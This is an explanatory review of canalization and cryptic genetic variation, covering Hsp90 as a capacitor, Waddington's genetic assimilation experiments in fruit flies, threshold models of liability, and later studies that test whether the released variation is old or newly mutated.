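# Canalization, Hsp90 and the release of cryptic genetic variation

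## What canalization, cryptic variation and capacitors are

Canalization is the evolved resistance of an organism's development to disturbance. When a trait is canalized, many genotypes (sets of genes) and many environments lead to the same phenotype (observable traits). A population can therefore carry cryptic genetic variation, meaning genetic differences with no visible effect until something unusual happens, such as severe heat or the loss of a particular protein. A capacitor is a gene or protein that hides these differences while it works and reveals them when it fails. The best-known candidate is Hsp90, an abundant protein that helps other proteins fold. Biologists have argued about it since 1998, when Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist found that fruit flies with too little Hsp90 develop many different abnormalities.

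### Waddington's argument

The British embryologist Conrad Waddington coined the term "canalization" in the early 1940s to explain why animals of the wild type, the form usual in nature, vary less than most mutants do. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* gives the example of mouse whiskers, from later work by Dun and Fraser. Normal mice almost always have 18 or 19 whiskers of a certain kind on each side of the snout. Mice with a mutation called *Tabby* have fewer on average, but the number also varies more, from 12 to 20. The mutation can't by itself account for the differences among these mice, because they all share it. They must also differ in other genes or in the conditions in which they grew. Normal mice presumably differ in the same ways, but with hardly any effect on their whiskers.

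Waddington's explanation, published in 1942, relies on stabilizing selection, which is selection against departures from an intermediate phenotype in either direction. If animals near the middle leave the most offspring, any genetic variant that pulls development back towards the middle has an advantage. Such variants accumulate over many generations, until development reaches the same end result despite small disturbances. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, described the outcome as normal organs and tissues in spite of "slight abnormalities of the genotype or of the external environment". His larger aim was to explain why naturalists kept finding inherited traits that looked as if use or exposure had produced them, when geneticists had no good evidence that acquired traits can be inherited. He thought canalization could explain this through genetic assimilation,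 in which selection turns a trait first seen only under a stimulus into one that appears without it.

Waddington also drew a picture of development, the epigenetic landscape. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* describes it as a sloping surface divided by ridges. Marbles roll down it, and each comes to rest in one of several valleys, which stand for stable outcomes such as becoming eye tissue or gut tissue. A marble pushed lightly up the side of its valley rolls back, and it ends up elsewhere only if it is pushed over the ridge. He drew the underside too, with genes as pegs and ropes running up from them to hold the surface in shape. Two embryos can have quite different ropes but the same surface. If one thick rope snaps in both, the surfaces may sag in different places, revealing the existing difference between their ropes.

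Disturbances to a phenotype can be environmental or genetic, and researchers measure resistance to each separately. According to *The phenotypic variance gradient*, researchers test environmental canalization by raising individuals of one genotype in several environments, and genetic canalization by raising individuals of several genotypes in one environment. A trait could resist one kind of disturbance well and the other poorly. Both tests measure robustness, which means low sensitivity of a phenotype to a specified kind of disturbance. Calling a trait canalized also claims that its robustness evolved under selection for a stable phenotype.

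The variability of mutants is weaker evidence for that stronger claim than it seems. Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, accepts that it shows the intact gene protects development against the small environmental accidents every embryo meets, but argues that it need not show any protection against mutations. Mutants may also vary more without having lost any special protective mechanism. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* showed that the face of a mouse embryo keeps its normal shape as long as *Fgf8*, a gene important for its growth, is active at more than about 40 percent of the usual level. Above that level, fluctuations in the gene's activity make no difference, but the same fluctuations change the face of a mutant with little *Fgf8*. Mutants would then vary more simply because of how the face's shape depends on *Fgf8* activity. It remains possible that selection put normal embryos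 in the range where fluctuations make no difference, but the extra variability alone can't show that it did.

### Variation that depends on conditions

A simple graph can illustrate cryptic genetic variation. Suppose a gene has two versions (alleles), A and B, so an individual can be AA, AB or BB. The graph shows the condition on the horizontal axis and the phenotype, say wing length, on the vertical axis, with one line for each genotype. All three lines are at 10 mm in condition 1, but they spread to 8, 10 and 12 mm in condition 2. Someone who measured wings only in condition 1 would conclude that the gene doesn't affect wing length.

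What matters for evolution is how much of the visible variation parents pass on to their offspring. The standard measure is the additive genetic variance, $V_A$, the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of alleles added together. For a single gene like this one,

$$V_A = 2pq\alpha^2$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies of the two alleles and $\alpha$ is the change in phenotype that each copy of B makes. With both alleles at a frequency of one half, $V_A$ is 0 in condition 1, where $\alpha$ is 0, and 2 mm² in condition 2, where $\alpha$ is 2 mm. The allele frequencies are the same in both cases. Selection for longer wings would get nowhere in condition 1, and in condition 2 it would start to work within a generation.

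The condition on the horizontal axis can be an environment, such as temperature, in which case the pattern is called a gene-by-environment interaction. It can also be the state of another gene. When a gene's effect depends on which variants are present at other genes, the interaction is called epistasis. Both kinds of interaction are common, but variation counts as cryptic only when the condition that reveals it has been rare or absent in the population's history, so that selection has had little chance to act on it. This excludes most variants that show these interactions. Variation is also cryptic only with respect to the phenotype under study. *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* notes that alleles with no visible effect on the organism can still alter its proteins or the activity of its genes. For instance, wild strains of the worm *Caenorhabditis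 elegans* build the same egg-laying organ even though the activity of a signalling pathway that controls it differs twofold between them.

Masel introduces the subject with an example of hidden genetic variation in yeast. A cell builds a protein by reading a gene until it reaches a stop signal, and a protein called Sup35 helps it stop there. Sup35 can also fold into a second form, a prion, which clumps together and leaves less Sup35 free to work. The cell then sometimes reads past the stop signal and adds extra amino acids to the end of a protein. The DNA beyond the signal determines which amino acids it adds. Yeast strains can differ in that stretch of DNA for a very long time without effect until the prion appears.

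*Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* raises a difficulty with Waddington's argument. A variant that only damps the effects of other variants has an epistatic effect on the trait, because its effect depends on what else is in the genome. But selection acts mainly on the additive part of variation, because reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes. Canalization therefore seems to require selection to act on the part of variation on which it is least effective. Canalization is also hard to test, because detecting a change in how variable a trait is takes far more data than detecting a change in its average.

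### Hsp90 and what happens when it runs short

A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to work. Many chains misfold or unfold again, and cells contain proteins called chaperones, including Hsp90, that prevent this. The proteins that depend on Hsp90 to reach or keep their working shape are called its clients. *Generators of Phenotypic Diversity in the Evolution of Pathogenic Microorganisms* describes many of them as kinases, which relay signals inside the cell, or transcription factors, which switch genes on and off. Both kinds help control development. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* reports that Hsp90 interacts directly or indirectly with about a tenth of the cell's proteins.

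Hsp90 could hide a mutation that changes one amino acid in a signalling protein and makes its fold less stable. Because Hsp90 recognizes characteristic structures in its clients rather than particular sequences, it can still bind the altered protein and keep it active. The signal keeps its usual strength and the animal looks normal. When the temperature rises, proteins throughout the cell begin to lose their shape and occupy the available Hsp90. The altered protein no longer gets the help it needs, the signal weakens, and a wing or an eye develops differently. A relative without the mutation has a more stable version of the protein and develops normally in the same heat. Masel points out that the hidden variant need not be in a client; it can also be in a gene that acts further down the same signalling pathway.

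Hsp90 can also enable a variant's effects through the same chemistry. A mutation might give a protein a new activity but also make it unstable, so that the activity exists only while Hsp90 stabilizes the protein. Reducing Hsp90 would then make the variant's effect disappear. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, call a gene that suppresses the effects of variants a buffer and one that enables them a potentiator. Hsp90 can be a buffer for some variants and a potentiator for others in the same cell.

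Experimenters can reduce Hsp90 activity with drugs or by breeding organisms with a damaged copy of its gene. The usual drug, geldanamycin, stops Hsp90 from working by binding to the site where it takes up ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for much of the cell's work. A drug may also have other effects, such as slowing growth. Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, tested for such effects in yeast by comparing geldanamycin with radicicol, an Hsp90 inhibitor of unrelated structure. Across 29 measures of cell shape, the responses of different yeast lines to the two drugs had a median correlation of 0.95. When the team shortened the growth period instead, the correlation with the geldanamycin response was 0.76. This is good evidence that geldanamycin changes cell shape mostly through Hsp90, at least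 at the low dose they used.

Many genes show epistasis with many others, but *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* argues that Hsp90's link to stress makes it a special candidate for a capacitor. A mutation that disables an ordinary gene starts in one individual and may well be lost when that individual dies. Severe stress reversibly lowers the available Hsp90 in every member of a population at once. The effects of hidden variants would then appear throughout the population, under the same conditions in which the old phenotype may have stopped working.

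### Four claims in one hypothesis

That story is attractive, and it runs several ideas together. Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, distinguish a narrow reading, on which Hsp90 contributes to the resistance of organisms to mutations and other common disturbances, from a more expansive one, on which its failure under stress promotes evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce heritable variation that selection can use. It helps to divide the hypothesis further, because different experiments bear on different parts of it:

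1. The released variation existed beforehand. Impairing Hsp90 reveals old genetic differences and does not create new ones.
2. Intact Hsp90 reduces the effects of mutations in general, including new mutations that selection has never sorted.
3. Some of the released variation is useful to the organisms that show it.
4. Natural selection favoured capacitance because of that usefulness.

The debate began with the observation that organisms vary more when Hsp90 is low. This does not establish even that the underlying genetic variation was already present. Siegal and Masel discuss evidence that a severe loss of Hsp90 lets transposable elements, pieces of DNA that can move to new places in the genome, cause new mutations. To show that the variation is old, researchers have to find the responsible variants in organisms whose Hsp90 was never impaired, or rule out new mutations in some other way.

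Even if all the released variation existed before Hsp90 was impaired, it doesn't follow that Hsp90 protects against mutations in general. For this reason, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues contrast a "selection" hypothesis with the "robustness" hypothesis. A made-up example shows how selection could make Hsp90 look like a buffer. Of 100 new mutations that affect fly wings, 30 change the wing only when Hsp90 is impaired, and the other 70 only when it works normally. Stabilizing selection removes 65 of the 70, because their effects are visible, and leaves the 30 alone. A researcher who then blocks Hsp90 will see 30 effects appear and five disappear, and may conclude that Hsp90 is a powerful buffer. In the original 100, blocking it would have made 30 effects appear and 70 disappear. Selection has already filtered standing variation, the genetic differences present in a population, in this way,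 so Schell and colleagues warn that it may be biased towards evidence of buffering.

Released variation may not be useful. Siegal and Masel describe many of the abnormalities that low Hsp90 produces in laboratory flies as monstrous and clearly irrelevant to adaptation. But Masel argues that hidden variants usually have slight effects even while hidden, enough for selection to remove the most destructive ones, so those that remain are better than average. Even so, a useful trait that appears only while Hsp90 is short may vanish once the stress has passed. To contribute to lasting adaptation, the release has to continue for enough generations for selection to make the trait independent of it, and in 2012 nobody knew whether it lasts that long.

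Selection might never have favoured Hsp90 for releasing variation, even if that variation regularly rescued populations. Cells need their proteins folded in every generation, which is enough to explain why Hsp90 exists, and its capacity to hide and reveal variants could be a side effect. The same doubt applies to canalization as a whole. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* lists selection for evolvability as only one possible origin, along with direct selection for robustness and the ordinary biochemistry of gene regulation, which might produce canalized behaviour without any selection for it. *Robustness* adds that resistance to mutations may have arisen as a by-product of resistance to environmental change.

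Masel defends the evolution of capacitance by comparing it to seed dormancy in annual plants. Keeping some seeds dormant each year lowers a plant's fitness in good years but lets its line survive a bad one. A lineage that occasionally switches on its hidden variants could likewise lose a little fitness regularly but, on rare occasions, gain a lot. This argument requires released variation to be useful at least occasionally, but it does not require Hsp90 to reduce the effects of mutations in general. Even if a gene exposes as many mutations as it hides, the hidden ones can still accumulate until the gene fails.

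## Selection experiments on flies: traits first caused by stress that become permanent

To test whether genetic assimilation can happen, Waddington picked an abnormality that fruit flies developed only after a heat shock and bred from the flies that had it. After about 14 generations, a few of their descendants developed it without the shock. Other experimenters have since obtained the same result with other traits, but they disagree about where the underlying genetic differences come from. The result is weaker evidence for canalization than Waddington thought.

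### Waddington's crossveinless flies

Short crossveins connect the long veins of a fruit fly's wing. Waddington took pupae of a wild strain from Edinburgh, 17 to 23 hours after they had formed their pupal cases, and kept them at 40°C for four hours. In about a third of the adults that emerged, the posterior crossvein had a gap or was missing. Unheated flies of the same strain always had normal wings. Geneticists call this kind of abnormality a phenocopy because it looks like the effect of a known mutation (here *crossveinless*) in a fly that doesn't have the mutation. Waddington only wanted to know how the trait would respond to selection, and had no reason to think that a missing crossvein helps a fly in the heat.

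He bred an upward line only from heated flies with a broken or missing crossvein, and a downward line only from heated flies with normal wings. From the fifth generation on, he heated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, because the shock worked best at that age. The table gives the percentage of heated flies that were crossveinless in some of the generations, usually out of more than a thousand flies per line.

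| Generation | Upward line | Downward line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 14 | 78.8% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 22.6% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

The jump at generation 5 is misleading, because it happened in both lines and must be due in large part to the better timing of the shock. The gap between the lines is better evidence of selection, since both received the same treatment in each generation. The gap grew from 7 percentage points in generation 3 to 78 in generation 16. The downward line then lost some of its progress, and Waddington could not explain why.

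In each generation he also let some upward-line pupae develop without the shock. All of these flies had normal crossveins until generation 14, when a few crossveinless ones appeared. By generation 16 they made up 1 to 2 percent. Waddington mated the crossveinless flies with one another and went on selecting among their descendants without heat shock. This produced four "high" lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies were crossveinless at 25°C, and nearly all were at 18°C. The trait was more common at the cooler temperature even though heat had first produced it. A brief shock at 40°C need not affect development in the same way as a difference of a few degrees within the normal range.

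Crosses between the lines showed that many genes were involved. When Waddington mated high-line flies with flies of the downward line, very few of the offspring were crossveinless. In the one cross he reported with the original Edinburgh strain, 6 percent of the offspring were crossveinless. In crosses with "low" lines, which descended from the upward line but had mostly normal wings, 24 to 80 percent were. The size of the high-line chromosomes' effect therefore depended on what the other parent contributed. Much of the effect came from the X chromosome, where the known *crossveinless* gene lies, but parts of the X far from that gene contributed too. Waddington suggested that the genes' effects add up, and that no fly of the original strain had enough of these genes together "to overtop some crucial threshold".

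In 1956 Waddington reported a more dramatic case. Flies have one pair of wings and, behind them, a pair of small balancing organs called halteres. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* describes how exposing embryos to ether vapour gave some of the flies enlarged halteres that resembled a second pair of wings. In fewer than 30 generations, selection produced flies that developed wing-like halteres without ether. In a 1996 repeat of the experiment, selection favoured particular variants of *Ubx*, a gene that helps determine what grows on the body segment that bears the halteres.

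In 1959, K. G. Bateman extended the work to four abnormalities of the wing veins. *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues, 2025) cites Bateman's study among those in which inbred laboratory flies failed to assimilate a trait. Flies in an inbred stock are almost genetically identical, so a breeder who picks the affected ones is choosing among flies that differ mostly by chance. If heat itself readily produced the heritable changes, it should have produced them in inbred flies too. The failure is evidence that assimilation needs existing genetic differences, although a small stock could also fail because the right mutation happened not to occur.

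### How a threshold can produce assimilation

A trait that starts as a response to heat can end up inherited. In *From epigenetic landscape to genetic assimilation*, Xue credits Bateman with the standard explanation, which treats the population as a distribution that moves across a threshold.

Suppose each fly has a liability, the unseen sum of all the genetic and non-genetic influences that push it towards the trait. Liability follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under ordinary conditions, a fly shows the trait only if its liability is above 4, and about 1 fly in 30,000 does. Stress lowers the threshold to 1.5 for every fly, so 6.7 percent now show the trait.

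A breeder stresses the flies and breeds only from those 6.7 percent. Their average liability is 1.94. Part of this is due to their genes and part to accidents of development, which they can't pass on. With a heritability ($h^2$) of 0.5, their offspring inherit half of the parents' advantage over the population mean ($S$), so the mean moves by

$$R = h^2 S = 0.5 \times 1.94 \approx 0.97$$

The ordinary threshold is now only about 3 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.12 percent of the offspring show the trait without any stress. That is nearly 40 times as many as before. If the variance and the thresholds stay the same, further rounds give these figures:

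| Rounds of selection | Mean liability | Show the trait under stress | Show it without stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 30% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1.55 | 52% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.93 | 67% | 1.9% |

Progress slows because a breeder who accepts two thirds of the flies is hardly selecting. The remedy is to breed from the flies that show the trait without stress, as Waddington did in generation 16. After two rounds, these are the 0.7 percent with a liability above 4. Breeding from them raises the mean liability to about 2.9, and 14 percent of the next generation show the trait in ordinary conditions.

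In this example, the alleles that raise liability were in the population from the start. They were cryptic because moving a fly from a liability of 0 to 2 changes nothing visible when the threshold is 4. The stress only makes some of these differences visible to the breeder, who would probably find no flies to select in a bottle of 1,000 unstressed ones. No gene mutates at any point, and no buffer evolves or breaks down.

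Waddington's own figures roughly fit this scheme. In generation 16 of the upward line, 85 percent of flies were crossveinless with the shock and 1 to 2 percent without it. If liability was normally distributed in his flies too, the thresholds with and without the shock were a little over 3 standard deviations apart. A third of the founding flies responded to heat, so with the same gap between thresholds, between one founder in a thousand and one in ten thousand should have been crossveinless without it, depending on how much one allows for the change in the timing of the shock. Waddington could easily have missed so few.

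The example doesn't explain why the ordinary threshold is so far from the mean. Waddington would say that stabilizing selection had canalized the normal vein, and he may be right. It's also possible that a crossvein forms whenever some signal is above a modest level, and that normal flies have plenty of the signal for unrelated reasons, as with *Fgf8* in the faces of mice. The flies would respond to selection the same way in either case, so their response can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

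Waddington also believed that selection stabilizes the new phenotype until development produces it as reliably as it once produced the old one. He considered whether the high lines had two separate sets of genes, one that stabilized the crossveinless outcome and another that replaced heat in switching development towards it, but the crosses gave him little evidence of this. Raju, Xue and Leibler (2023) modelled the process mathematically in *A theoretical perspective on Waddington's genetic assimilation experiments*. Their model includes the valleys of Waddington's landscape, and Xue reports that it reproduces the qualitative results of the experiments and can be reconciled with Bateman's threshold. If the landscape and the threshold both predict that the percentages will rise, observing the rise doesn't favour either, so Xue asks for more quantitative experiments. In a 2022 preprint, *Reexamining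 Waddington*, Marzec, Dworkin and colleagues concluded that genetic assimilation requires neither canalization nor new mutations. The threshold example, which involves neither, shows that this conclusion is at least coherent.

### Old variants or new mutations

Waddington considered whether the heat shock had caused mutations, and gave two reasons against it. His lines differed in so many genes that many separate mutations would have been needed. And with over a thousand flies in most generations, a mutation that arose in one fly could hardly have become common in so short a time, unless it arose in many flies at once. He thought that existing differences in the Edinburgh strain were enough to explain the results, but he could not read the flies' DNA to check whether new mutations had also played a part.

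Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues (2017), in *Canalization by selection of de novo-induced mutations*, followed Waddington's procedure and did check. Ugo Cappucci, a member of the team, describes the work in detail in a doctoral thesis. They caught flies near two towns in central Italy, Paliano and Carpineto Romano, and bred about 100 parents for each population, keeping DNA from every one. They then heated pupae to 40°C for four hours, generation after generation. About 25 percent of the Paliano flies and 12 percent of the Carpineto flies had some abnormality, such as blistered wings or misshapen eyes. Many of these abnormalities could not be made heritable, but the team eventually fixed four traits, meaning that the flies kept them without heat:

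| Trait | When it appeared or spread | Change in the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Dark eyes (*sepia*) | Fixed by generation 9 | Large deletion affecting two neighbouring genes |
| Gnarled bristles (*forked*) | Six mutant males in generation 6 | Deletion of four DNA letters |
| Misshapen bristles (*singed*) | Five mutant males in generation 12 | Transposon insertion |
| Tumours (*cactus*) | Increased from generation 7, fixed by generation 12 | Transposon insertion |

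The team searched the parents' DNA for the two deletions and two transposon insertions, and found none. They concluded that heat disturbs the development of the flies exposed to it and, separately, causes mutations in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. A breeder who keeps choosing flies with gnarled bristles will at first choose phenocopies, whose offspring are normal unless heated. If a mutation that gnarls the bristles then arises, the breeder will choose its carriers too, and their offspring will keep the trait. An observer who looked at the flies but not their DNA would think that the original response to heat had become heritable.

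This can clearly happen, but some of the evidence is less secure than it looks. The test for the *forked* deletion, as Cappucci describes it, detects the intact gene, so a mother with one intact and one deleted copy would have passed. The breeding records make such a mother unlikely, because *forked* is on the X chromosome and half of her sons would have had gnarled bristles even without heat. The *cactus* insertion is harder to rule out among the parents, because the team copied the DNA with PCR, which can miss a long insertion when an intact copy of the gene is also present.

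It's also unclear how much the heat contributed. The team found more transposon activity in heated flies and new insertions in the offspring of heated males (a severe loss of Hsp90 can also mobilize transposons). They saw no abnormal flies in the unheated stocks. But mutations also arise without heat, and estimating how many of the four were due to heat would require searching through just as many unheated flies. The *singed* males appeared without any earlier phenocopy, so there was no response to heat to assimilate. Cappucci accepts that this was an ordinary mutation that selection then fixed.

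The study doesn't show that Waddington was wrong about cryptic variation, although Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, interpreted it that way. All four traits can each result from damage to a single gene, and the team noticed them because they resembled well-known mutants. This kind of search is good at finding single mutations with large effects. Waddington's crossveinless lines differed in many genes, and nobody found a new mutation in them. The 1953 paper reports important effects of the X chromosome and many contributing genes, contrary to Cappucci's remark that Waddington traced the trait to two mutations on two autosomes (chromosomes other than X and Y).

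Sabarís and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two explanations better, because it included selection without heat. They started from four inbred lines of flies descended from a wild population, called D208, D437, D820 and D907. They also let flies from all four interbreed for five generations to produce a mixed population of about 1,250. Their trait was ectopic veins, extra pieces of vein in the wing, which a shock of four hours at 40°C induces in some flies. From each population they kept:

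- a heated line, in which they bred from flies with extra veins after the shock;
- a control line, with neither heat nor selection;
- where possible, a line taken from the controls, in which they selected for extra veins without ever heating the flies.

In the mixed population, extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation of the heated line onward. Further selection without heat then continued until every fly had the trait. But the line that never received a heat shock also evolved extra veins, and did so again when the team repeated the experiment, so selection could produce the trait without any effect of heat on DNA.

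To find the genes involved, the team sequenced DNA pooled from 100 females of each population and compared how common each variant was before and after selection. The heated lines had no more new transposon insertions than the others. In the heated lines, no new insertion had reached a frequency of 50 percent, and only eight had passed 10 percent. All eight were outside protein-coding sequences, and none was associated with a gene whose activity had changed. Very rare insertions might have had a cumulative effect, but they are a poor explanation for a trait that almost every fly had.

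The most consistent change involved an old transposon insertion that some of the founding flies already carried in *Cad96Ca*, a gene for a signalling protein. The insertion lies near the end of the gene, in a part that cells copy into RNA but don't translate into protein. It became much more common in all the selected lines, heated or not, and the gene's activity fell. When the team reduced the activity of *Cad96Ca* in the wings of other flies, those flies grew extra veins in similar places. The team didn't remove the insertion to see whether the veins returned to normal, so the evidence that this variant contributes to the extra veins is strong but incomplete. Other genes clearly mattered in the mixed population, because its extra veins were more extensive than those any single gene produced.

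The inbred lines gave the best test of Bateman's result. D437 and D820 died out after three generations of heating, and D208 never assimilated the trait. D907 did, which is surprising for an inbred line, and it also responded to selection without heat. Its DNA had 3.9 times as much genetic variation as D208's. Much of what changed under selection lay in one stretch of chromosome 3, about 14 million DNA letters long. About 30 percent of the founding copies of this stretch contained an inversion, a segment that runs in the opposite direction. Inverted and normal copies rarely exchange DNA, so differences between them can survive inbreeding that removes differences elsewhere. Selection eliminated the inverted copies and left the normal ones, which carried the *Cad96Ca* insertion.

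D907 could therefore respond because it was less uniform than an inbred line should be, so this exception supports the rule. Its response also counts against the idea that heat acts mainly through epigenetic inheritance (heritable changes in gene activity without changes in DNA), because such changes should have been possible in D208 too. However, the comparison rests on one selection experiment with D907, and Sabarís and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate genetic from epigenetic effects in the more varied mixed population.

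Two further findings complicate Waddington's account. The variation in D907 was old, but it wasn't entirely cryptic. Some D907 flies had extra veins at normal temperatures, so selection could start without heat. Waddington's founding stock showed no crossveinless flies without heat, so in practice he needed the shock. Heat also influenced which variants selection favoured. In the mixed population, the heated and unheated lines shared some changes in gene activity, including the one in *Cad96Ca*, but each also had changes of its own. A trait that looks the same in two lines can therefore have a partly different genetic basis, depending on the conditions of selection. Bateman had seen signs of such differences between heated and unheated lines, but assumed that selection had picked the same alleles in both.

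*Hsp83*, the fly's gene for Hsp90, became less active in both selected D907 lines, and flies with one defective copy of it can develop extra veins. Rutherford and Lindquist had earlier selected for abnormalities that low Hsp90 reveals, much as Waddington selected for those that heat reveals.

The evidence favours old variants as the main source of assimilation for traits like extra veins, which many genes affect and for which a population already has plenty of relevant variation. Fanti and colleagues found a different mechanism that produces the same appearance, and it may matter more when there are few founders and a single broken gene is enough. Experimenters can't distinguish the two from the percentages of affected flies alone. They need DNA from the founders, and a line selected without stress also helps a great deal.

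### From the laboratory to natural evolution

In the fly experiments, the experimenters chose which flies reproduced, and they selected for traits that were useless or harmful. Waddington expected that selecting for another abnormality that heat produced, such as miniature wings, would have had much the same outcome. The experiments show that selection can make an induced trait permanent within 10 or 20 generations, but not how often natural selection does so.

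In the threshold example, selection for higher liability fades as more flies show the trait under stress, even though most still need the stress to show it. Waddington got around this by breeding from unheated flies. In nature, if the stress came in every generation and every animal responded to it well, an animal that developed the trait without the stress would have no advantage. Depending on the stress must therefore carry some disadvantage. For instance, the stress might be an unreliable signal, so that some animals fail to develop the trait when they need it.

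Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, examined this problem with a simulation. In simplified form, each individual's trait in their model is

$$T = N + EP + z$$

where $N$ is the contribution of genes with a fixed effect, $P$ that of genes whose effect depends on the environment $E$, and $z$ is random variation. At first $E$ is 0, so differences in $P$ are invisible. Then the environment changes abruptly and stays changed, and the best value of $T$ moves with it. Individuals can reach the new optimum through $N$, through $P$ or through both. Genetic assimilation means that $N$ gradually takes over from $P$. The simulations suggest that this would usually take much longer than a real environment stays stable, so Scheiner and colleagues consider assimilation in Waddington's original sense unlikely. *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle* (2026)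 reaches a related result mathematically: assimilation stalls when responding to the environment costs nothing and produces a perfectly adapted phenotype.

These models describe a trait that varies continuously, with an optimum that individuals can reach by either route. They are compatible with the fly experiments, in which the breeder kept selecting for a stronger response, but they imply that the speed of assimilation in a laboratory is a poor guide to its speed in the wild.

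An experiment on the worm *Caenorhabditis remanei* is somewhat closer to natural conditions, because the trait was survival itself. In the original populations, a heat shock of 36.8°C often killed young worms, but far fewer died if they had first spent time at a milder high temperature. In *Rapid Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Shifting Thresholds of Genetic Assimilation*, Sikkink, Reynolds and colleagues (2014) selected worms for surviving the shock, and the selected lines rapidly evolved to withstand it without the milder exposure. The researchers did not have to choose animals by their appearance, but they still decided how severe the heat was and when it came.

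A mutation can also reveal a hidden trait. Some zebrafish with two defective copies of the gene *mef2ca* develop abnormal facial skeletons. *Variable paralog expression underlies phenotype variation* reports that when researchers bred fish from families in which these abnormalities were common among mutants, the abnormalities eventually appeared in fish with two intact copies too. The fish had already differed in the activity of several related genes, but these differences had no visible effect while *mef2ca* worked. Selection among the mutants favoured low activity in these genes and in *mef2ca* itself, until even fish without the mutation were affected.

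## What happens when Hsp90 is lowered in living organisms

When researchers lower Hsp90 in flies, plants, yeast, fish or beetles, the organisms become more varied. Some of the new traits are heritable, and a few persist after Hsp90 returns to normal. Rutherford and Lindquist established the usual procedure, which is to reduce Hsp90 with a mutation or a drug, look for unusual individuals, and breed from them. This has produced good evidence that hidden heritable differences exist, but more mixed evidence that the traits are useful. The best-documented useful trait in an animal, small eyes in a beetle, may be due less to Hsp90 than it seems.

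### Flies

Flies can live with one working copy of *Hsp83*, the gene for Hsp90, and most that do look normal. But Rutherford and Lindquist found that some had deformed eyes, wings, legs or bristles, and that almost any part of the adult body could be affected. Hsp90 inhibitors had the same effect.

The abnormalities that appeared in flies depended on the strain. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, report that repeatedly lowering Hsp90 in one strain keeps producing that strain's typical defects, and that abnormal flies have offspring with similar defects. This suggests that inherited differences influence which defects appear. If a shortage of Hsp90 only made development less reliable, all strains should produce much the same mixture of defects, and breeding from a fly with an abnormal eye shouldn't produce more flies with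 abnormal eyes.

The best-studied trait is a deformed eye. The experimenters mated one affected male with a few normal females related to him, then mated their deformed descendants with one another. In the fourth generation they set up three "high" lines, selected for the deformity, and three "low" lines, selected against it. By generation 15, 80 to 90 percent of flies in the high lines had deformed eyes, and almost none in the low lines did.

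Meanwhile, natural selection had eliminated the *Hsp83* mutation from both sets of lines, because flies that carried it reproduced less well. The high lines kept their deformed eyes even with two working copies of the gene. Rutherford and colleagues explain this with the same threshold model that accounts for Waddington's crossveinless flies. In this model, selection for deformed eyes accumulated so many alleles favouring the deformity that flies crossed the threshold without any shortage of Hsp90.

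The trait in a line with so few founders could also come from a new mutation, as in the experiments of Fanti and colleagues, especially since a severe loss of Hsp90 can mobilize transposons. But Rutherford and Lindquist found that several genetic differences contributed to the trait, and it's unlikely that all of them arose in a few flies at the right time.

The threshold model also predicts that some abnormalities should vanish when Hsp90 is low. Rutherford and colleagues estimate that halving Hsp90 weakens the signal that controls certain bristle numbers by more than two standard deviations. Suppose a fly has the normal number whenever its signal is between a lower and an upper threshold. Weakening every fly's signal makes some normal flies abnormal by pushing them below the lower threshold, but it also brings some flies from above the upper threshold into the normal range. Rutherford and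 colleagues say their data contain both effects. An experimenter who looks only for new abnormalities in normal-looking flies will miss the second effect and think of Hsp90 purely as a buffer.

They also report that Hsp90 has little effect on traits that normally vary from fly to fly, and none on differences between a fly's left and right wings. It strongly affects traits that hardly ever vary, such as fixed bristle numbers. This fits the threshold model well, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that Hsp90 protects against mutations of every kind.

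Variation can increase without involving hidden genetic differences, as a study of fruit fly behaviour illustrates. Fruit flies are normally most active around dawn and dusk. Coculla, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Hsp90 buffers behavioral variability by regulating Pdf transcription in clock neurons*, recorded the activity of flies with various defects in *Hsp83*. In the worst-affected group, which had one mild and one severe mutation, only 44 percent of flies synchronized their activity with the lights coming on, compared with 84 percent of normal flies. In constant darkness, most mutants still had a daily rhythm of about 24 hours, but their time of peak activity varied more from fly to fly than it did in normal flies.

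The team traced much of this to PDF, a signalling molecule that keeps different groups of clock neurons in step. Flies with too little Hsp90 make less PDF. When the team restored *Hsp83* in the clock neurons of flies with the mild mutation, the flies' activity peaks lined up as closely as those of control flies. The extra variation therefore disappeared when Hsp90 was restored, whereas the deformed eyes had persisted. The mutants may have differed in hidden alleles, but poorly synchronized neurons could also make genetically identical flies behave differently. Distinguishing these explanations would require breeding from flies with unusual rhythms.

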